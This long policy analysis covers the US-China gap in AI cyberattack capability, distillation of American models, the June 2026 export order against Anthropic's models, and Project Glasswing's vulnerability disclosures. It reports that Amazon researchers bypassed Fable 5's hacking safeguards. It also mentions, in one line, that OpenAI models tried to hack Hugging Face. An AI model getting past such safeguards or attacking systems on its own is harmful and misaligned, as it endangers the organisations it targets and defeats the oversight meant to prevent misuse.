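Early tests suggested that rivals were well behind the top American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 didn't write a single exploit that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, another test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American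 models.

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones in the spring, so Kimi K3 was only about five months behind on that range. Those gaps look larger because American models improved a great deal in those five months. The poor ExploitBench result may have a separate cause, as The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers about other subjects.

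Z.ai has published its own scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash programs by using known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on ExploitBench, behind those two. The CyberGym win is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking, since Epoch AI suspected as early as June that the best models had reached that test's practical ceiling. And if Z.ai tested the public versions of the American models, safeguards may have lowered those models' scores.

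Epoch AI's index provides an outside check. In October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mythos Preview scored 165. Epoch AI estimated from this a lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Six months after Anthropic's announcement, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's score on the index.

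On 8 December AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, Doing Life, as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker ways of logging in switched off. Kimi took it over in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi succeeded once on a harder version of the same network, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished.

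AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, but it ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and the model did not refuse any requests. Each successful attack cost about $42.

| Test | Later model | Earlier model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
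| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | about 5 months |

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts about China were fairly accurate. McGuire wrote in April that China was about seven months behind. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost exactly seven months later. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a model that matches Mythos 5 should at least match Mythos Preview. Amodei's May estimate of six to 12 months was right only at its lower end. Jie Tang correctly predicted that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year, although a competitor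 of his company built it.

The earlier trend suggested that Chinese models would need more time to match Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend and Chinese models had stayed four to seven months behind it, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up, which means until at least March 2027. Either Chinese developers sped up, or the ranges don't measure part of Mythos Preview's advantage. The second explanation has some support, because AISI's December comparison covers taking over networks, while Kimi K3's worst result was in writing browser exploits.

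The December result is therefore good evidence that the seven months McGuire wanted to use for repairs are over, at least for attacks on small company networks. It is weaker evidence that a Chinese model can do everything Mythos Preview could do in April.

### How far to trust the figures

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and one that succeeds in two could have a rate from about 3% to 56%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 may be equally good on Doing Life, or one may be several times better than the other. AISI's claim has more support than this one result, because the two models did about equally well on all three ranges, but the match is still rough.

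The choice of tests also changes the answer. In the spring, Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind in general ability. It later put them six to seven months behind in hacking, which suggests that China is weaker at hacking than at other things. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one at hacking. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests.

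The size of the gap also depends on spending. Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder, measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human. For GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's coding model, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of two million. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind. A government that spends five times as much per target as the testers did might make up much of that gap, especially with cheap models. AISI estimates that a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the Chinese model about 70 times for the price of one run of the American model. But more runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to get stuck early.

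The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no security staff watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The Last Ones also includes a route planted for the attacker to find. These conditions make all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company, but they don't obviously favour either country. The tests would not show whether one country's models were better at staying hidden.

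The tests cover only public models, while a government may use secret ones, and this is a more serious problem for the argument about countries. American companies have stronger models in-house before they release them, so the real American lead could be longer than the gap between release dates. It could also be shorter if Chinese agencies get a model before the public does. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but its weights only in November.

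The most extreme claim is a rumour, mentioned by CSIS, that China had a more scalable and autonomous version of Mythos a few years ago. No public test can rule that out, but it would be surprising. AISI notes that two years before Mythos Preview, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. To have had anything like Mythos by then, the Chinese state would have had to be far ahead of every company in the world, including China's own, or, more plausibly, to have built a specialised system for finding flaws that was not a language model.

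Even without a secret model, a country with weaker AI models may not be behind in hacking. CSIS estimates that China trains hundreds of thousands of people for this work, and it cites the Dutch military intelligence service, which considers China "on an even footing" with the United States in offensive operations. AISI tests models on their own, but a skilled team could help a weaker model past the step where it gets stuck, and so do things that the model could not do in the tests.

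### A lead that renews itself and a lead that runs out

By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, American models had advanced further. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network that follows many of the recommended defences and has no planted route in. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both failed on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

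Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start and that nobody was guarding the network. Still, no open-weight model has done anything comparable. Martin says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

So the United States still has a lead of several months, although the one it had in April is gone. A lead in the newest capability lasts as long as American developers keep improving their models as fast as their rivals do. AISI means this kind of lead when it writes that the gap "has broadly held". A lead in reaching a fixed level of capability, such as that of Mythos Preview, ends permanently when a rival reaches that level.

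People who argue for using the lead often don't distinguish between the two kinds of lead. McGuire's view that each extra month secures another bank or hospital depends on a fixed lead, because the flaws in a hospital's old software don't become harder to exploit when an American company releases a better model. A renewing lead helps those who can repair quickly every time. If a browser's makers find a flaw with the newest model and the fix reaches users within two months, a rival five months behind will be too late to exploit it, and will be too late again for the next flaw.

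For slower operators, the length of the lead can determine whether a rival has time to exploit a flaw before they fix it. The water utility in the invented example installed its fix 200 days after the flaw was found. A rival seven months behind would have been just too late to exploit the flaw, while one five months behind would have had about seven weeks. But if the utility had needed two years, either rival would have had around a year and a half, and steadily improving American models would mainly have added to the list of fixes waiting for its one engineer.

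How long a fixed lead lasts also depends on how capable an attacker must be to threaten the target. After its April test, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. AISI and CAISI reached the same conclusion about Kimi K3 in July, after the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. For the weakest networks, the lead that began on 7 April lasted about 100 days, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. An organisation with defences as good as Zero Energy's may have until some time in 2027.

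## How does the capability spread, and can the spread be slowed?

China's developers could catch up with Mythos Preview by building a comparable model themselves, by training one on the answers of American models, or by stealing an American model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Chinese hackers could also use a restricted American model without permission. Once any developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone can get it, including criminals who could not have built one. Each route requires a different countermeasure, and some countermeasures also prevent defenders from using the models.

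### Building it independently

Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as its own work. The company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and credited all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Part of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and whatever worked is strengthened. Z.ai had the model practise hacking in controlled environments, Axios reports. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from its own attempts without a better model to show it the answer.

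Outsiders can't easily stop this kind of progress, except by limiting the computing power it requires. But American agencies dispute that Z.ai made its progress alone, and accuse it of collecting billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The method saves computing because the developer obtains each difficult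 answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The US government objects to companies that get around these restrictions with false accounts and intermediaries that hide who is asking. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects Anthropic's figures. Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are allegations against Anthropic's competitors, and no independent party has checked the counts.

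In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named these four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. The agencies said the campaigns began in late 2024 and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

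The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report on 20 November. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models. The committees had spent seven months on document requests, classified briefings and meetings with AI developers. On distillation, though, the foreword relies on earlier federal investigations, so the report does not independently confirm what the agencies had alleged.

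### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

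The public record doesn't settle how much of China's progress comes from distillation, but it fits poorly with the view that distillation explains nearly all of it. On SCSP's chart of general ability, China was about 26 points behind in September 2023 and about three points behind in January 2025. Most of that period came before the campaigns that the agencies describe. By November 2025, with the campaigns under way, the gap had grown to about nine points. The companies with the most reported exchanges also didn't build the best models. Moonshot's Kimi leads the open-weight models, yet Anthropic attributes over eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba. However, Moonshot may have escaped detection more often, or taken more from other American companies.

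Distillation has a further limit for hacking, because a student model can learn only from the answers its teacher model gives. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers contains few answers to such requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Fable 5, Anthropic's public model. But Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

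Taking over a network depends more than writing an exploit does on general skills such as planning, coding and keeping track of a long task. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign targeted these skills. Distillation may therefore have helped Kimi K3.1 Pro match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Distillation is less likely to explain the House committees' most worrying example, an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

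The best test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models, then compare the two versions' hacking ability. No outsider has the data to do this. A cautious reading is that distillation saves Chinese developers months of work, and that without it they would still reach each capability, but later. Amodei made a similar claim in a July statement on Anthropic's website, writing that distillation can't make China equal to the United States but can bring it "within a few months".

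### Theft and unauthorised use

Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way for a rival to get the capability. The thief would have the whole model, could remove its safeguards and would need only enough chips to run it. The lead over that rival would end on the day of the theft. The main American accusations of 2026 are that Chinese companies collected models' answers, not that they stole weights. This is only weakly reassuring, because a spy agency that had the weights of Mythos Preview would have strong reason to keep that secret.

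Unauthorised use gives a rival less, because the developer still runs the model, can watch for suspicious requests and can close an account. Giving more organisations access lets defenders check more software, but it also increases the risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how wider access became a problem in the spring. The US government approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations that were to get Mythos, many of them abroad. According to The Washington Post, Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. Other outlets named it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

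No public evidence shows that anyone in China used Mythos this way, but the dispute damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic shortly before the company released its next models.

### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of these safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

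Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with White House officials on 11 June. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic refused, and at 5:21 pm it received an order under export-control powers.

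The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so to obey the order it had to withdraw both models from everyone, which it did by about 10 pm.

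The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. Officials said that the method unlocked dangerous abilities, and one person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Another official applied the argument for using a lead to a domestic developer, telling Axios that a model at the level of Mythos should be released only once the government's own national security systems were ready for it.

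Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had produced only routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one demonstration exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, agreed that the requests were ordinary for a defender. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if a Chinese model could already do the same work, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not keep this capability from China.

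Anthropic regained access in stages. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and more joint research. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

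### What the order did to the lead and to defenders

The order probably did little to lengthen the lead. Anthropic was already blocking users in China and other adversary countries. The order may have interrupted the collection of Fable 5's answers for 19 days, but it did not affect Chinese developers' own training. GLM-5.2 came out during the shutdown, and its skill at long, independent tasks impressed many people in Silicon Valley. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for "cutting each other off".

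Defenders lost less than the headlines suggested, at least at first, because many Glasswing members had been using the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that the networking company Cisco and Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, both kept it. Those who relied on the new models lost up to 19 days, about 9% of the seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would not get access.

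The order may have had a more lasting effect on what developers let their models do. A filter cannot easily distinguish an attacker from a defender who writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic admits that its new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter that Stamos organised against the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that some of them feared companies would now remove abilities that defenders rely on. Such a filter could hinder a hospital's security team more than it hinders a foreign intelligence service, which can use an unfiltered Chinese model.

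### Open-weight release and Z.ai's two-week delay

Publishing a model's weights spreads the capability furthest, and nobody can reverse it. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

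Chinese developers have begun to hesitate before publishing model weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, some in the Linux kernel.

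So a Chinese company ran a small version of Project Glasswing. But two weeks is enough time to test a model and far too little to repair much. If finding a flaw and publishing a fix takes three months, as assumed earlier, no user would have a fix by the time the weights came out. Z.ai's partners could do little more than warn their customers or report the worst flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over GLM-5.3 after the release. Anthropic, by contrast, still limited the Mythos line to vetted partners in September, five months after it announced Mythos Preview.

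Longer delays may follow. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would keep the models from criminals and smaller states for a time, but the Chinese government could still use them against the United States.

### Ways to lengthen the lead

| Measure | How it slows a rival | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
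| Restricted release | Keeps the model and its answers from rivals | Defenders outside the chosen group go without |
| Export controls on chips | Leave rivals less computing to train and run models | Little direct cost |
| Export controls on models | Bar foreign users | Allies lose access, and so does everyone else if the developer can't check nationality |
| Security of weights | Prevents a rival from copying the whole model | Little, though it may limit where the model can run |
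| Measures against distillation | Make it harder to collect answers in bulk | Some legitimate users and researchers run into the filters |

Restricted release delayed the spread somewhat, but it is less effective when the developer sells a public version of the same model. Mythos 5 has never been on general sale, but the public Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within about five months. Withholding Fable 5 too would have protected the lead better, but it would have denied ordinary users a strong model.

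Chip controls look better for defenders, because they take nothing away from American hospitals or banks. Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than American ones without American chips. But the controls have gaps. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to some of Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. The shortage of computing power also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to distil. Washington announced further limits on 16 November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

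Extending a seven-month lead to nine months would help repairs only slightly. With the example values used earlier, the country would neutralise 41% of the vulnerabilities a rival finds, up from 39%, if half the systems install a fix within a month. If that takes two years, the share would rise from about 5% to 7%.

Measures against distillation do little harm to defenders if the developer applies them openly. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Anthropic at first switched suspected distillation requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected that honest users might get worse answers and never know why. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. So far the government has mostly shared warnings and encouraged companies to coordinate, which left Lawfare "underwhelmed".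 Measures against distillation also affect only future training, and can't take back the answers that Chinese companies have already collected.

Better security for model weights is worthwhile whatever else a government does, because a single theft would cancel the benefit of all other measures. It matters most for the newest models. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, a rival would gain much less by stealing Mythos Preview than by stealing a model that can defeat AISI's hardest network.

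The Stimson Center objects to restriction altogether, arguing that it works only briefly, draws money and attention away from repairs, and concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. It notes that the Trump administration proposed to cut CISA's budget for 2027 by $700 million. Restriction and repair do not have to compete, since chip controls cost far less than a national repair programme and come out of different budgets. But a government gains little from delaying its rival if it also cuts CISA, the agency that helps utilities with their security.

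### Should dangerous models be open?

In July many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, after reports that officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese ones. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and wrote that a ban would not make attacks harder, because attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. The House committees still want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, because they worry about dependence on China and hidden faults in the models. Those concerns are separate from the spread of hacking skill.

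Amodei thinks open weights can carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that this would require China's participation. He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

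Supporters of open models can point to a good example from July, when OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. A defender who has downloaded a model can run it on sensitive records without sending them to another company, and without the risk that a provider's filter will block legitimate work. The House committees accept part of this argument. They want the United States to build its own open-weight models so that American defenders don't have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

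Vetted access would have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had arranged it before the attack. It seems less likely to help the thousands of small organisations that have never applied for it. An open model may be the only one available to them during an emergency, but attackers can download it too.

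## What did companies with early access find and fix?

Restricting Mythos Preview was worthwhile only if the organisations with access fixed a lot of software before anyone could download a comparable model for free. They had about seven months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Most of the launch partners make software or equipment that other organisations depend on, such as operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services. They could use Mythos Preview to defend their own programs and to check open-source ones, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned as far as they could. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Of the $4 million in donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects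 and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

The June expansion took the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had barely covered. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO also received access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

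The argument for a lead depends on the developer giving the model to people who can fix vulnerabilities, and Anthropic largely did so. Many of the new members were suppliers, and a supplier that fixes its product helps all its customers. A water utility with one engineer isn't the sort of organisation that gets invited, so it benefits only when its suppliers publish patches and the engineer installs them.

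In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the least restricted of its three new levels of access. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards at the most restricted level stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 and those at the middle level stopped it on none, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

### What the partners reported

On 22 May Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

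By October, the partners' total for April to July alone was at least 129,000 verified flaws, The Hacker News reports. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500 by then. More than 33,000 of the combined flaws were of high or critical severity. The partners' figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

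These are counts of flaws found, not flaws fixed, and outsiders can't check most of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But the secrecy would also keep outsiders from knowing if the programme was fixing only a few of the many flaws it found.

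Some repairs were visible in public releases. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check new code before release.

### Companies with the model and companies without it

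Disclosures might have risen in 2026 even without Glasswing, because everyone's AI tools were improving. To isolate the effect of access, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 companies that had the model with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. The 13 are the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms range from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers. None of them could join later, because since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies with Chinese majority owners from all its models.

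Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all come from the CVE register, and 720 appear only in China's national database. He mainly compares the six months before the launch with the six months after.

Difference-in-differences compares the change at companies with access to the change at companies without it. In a made-up example, companies with access go from 30 disclosed flaws a month to 75 (2.5 times as many), while the others go from four to five (1.25 times as many). The growth that both groups shared presumably had a cause other than access. Dividing it out leaves a doubling (2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2), which is the estimated effect of access.

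This comparison works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate if nobody had received the model. Mosk found no significant difference between their trends in the months before access. He also ran the calculation as if the model had launched in April 2025 and found no effect.

Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and the 13 companies' disclosures nearly doubled in March 2026. Mosk therefore treats March as a month of partial access and measures the month-by-month effect from February. His main estimate still counts March as a month before access, which probably understates the effect slightly.

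| Measure, for companies with access | Before | Change Mosk attributes to access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per company each month | 29 | about 36 more (+120%) |
| High-impact flaws per company each month | 14 | about 23 more (+150%) |
| Time to fix a reported flaw | about the same as other companies | no slower |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | 1.4% | 0.9 percentage points lower |
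| Flaws exploited within three months, all 13 companies | about 6.5 a month | no clear change |

Flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password about doubled, so the changes in the first four rows don't come from adding trivial bugs to the register. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the skipped password check in the invented pump program, increased about as much. The model therefore didn't find only memory errors, which suit AI because a crash confirms that the model is right.

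The median time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the companies weren't just clearing out old reports.

### How much of the increase came from Mythos?

The clearest sign of the model at work is the number of flaws that companies' own staff found. The average company published about four of these a month before access and 32 afterwards. But they make up only about a third of the total rise in the companies' disclosures, or two-fifths on a looser count. (The total rise was much larger than the 36 a month that Mosk attributes to access.)

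Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, although outsiders did not have Mythos Preview. Most of the increase came from people who were not credited with finding any flaws in 2024. Some may have been newcomers using ordinary AI tools. If they searched Microsoft's and Google's products more than Chinese routers, the comparison would overstate Mythos's effect by including some of their work.

Mosk also compared the 13 companies with 26 large firms outside China that weren't members at the launch, including chipmakers, banks and security companies. The increase in this comparison was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two results.

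Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison in other ways. Even the 27 best known disclosed only about five flaws a month each. They also had Chinese AI models, so the study measures the benefit of Mythos over those models rather than the benefit of having AI at all. Mosk looked for signs that the government had tightened China's disclosure rules in the spring, which would have distorted the result, and found none.

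Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they might have searched harder for flaws in 2026 even without early access. It also gave them free computing along with the model, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI suspects that older models could have found many of the same flaws, but that question is still open.

I would be surprising if none of the increase came from Mythos, given the eightfold rise in the companies' own finds.

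 The size of Mythos's share is much less certain than the doubling in Mosk's headline result.

### Did the flood of finds slow down repairs?

Mosk measured repair times using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's maker. The programme records when it reported each flaw and publishes a notice once the fix is out. The companies with access did not become slower at fixing flaws relative to other companies, and the figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, also kept up, typically shipping a fix within a day of a flaw's publication.

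This supports the premise that software makers can write fixes before the lead runs out, but it covers only publicly disclosed flaws. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies, while the roughly 50 early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The partners may have fixed many of the others without disclosing them, in systems that only they run, or those flaws may still be unfixed. Mosk thinks fixing flaws may become the main constraint. His study follows flaws only as far as the software maker's fix, so it can't show whether a hospital or power company installed it.

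### Why the share exploited fell and the number did not

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If companies disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them, the share is 1.5%. If the companies then disclose 800 and attackers still exploit six, the share falls to 0.75%.

Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the early-access companies' newly disclosed flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Total disclosures grew by two-thirds or more, so the share exploited fell. It fell mainly because fewer of the disclosed flaws were already in use by attackers when they became public. This is almost bound to happen when a model finds flaws by reading code, because many other flaws are discovered only when somebody notices an attack. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

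For a country hoping to use its lead, the number of exploited flaws matters more. If early access let companies remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, attackers should eventually have fewer zero-days, but the number they exploit hasn't fallen yet. It may be too early to tell, since by the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Attackers also use only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. The figures rule out a doubling of attacks on these companies' products but not a moderate rise or fall.

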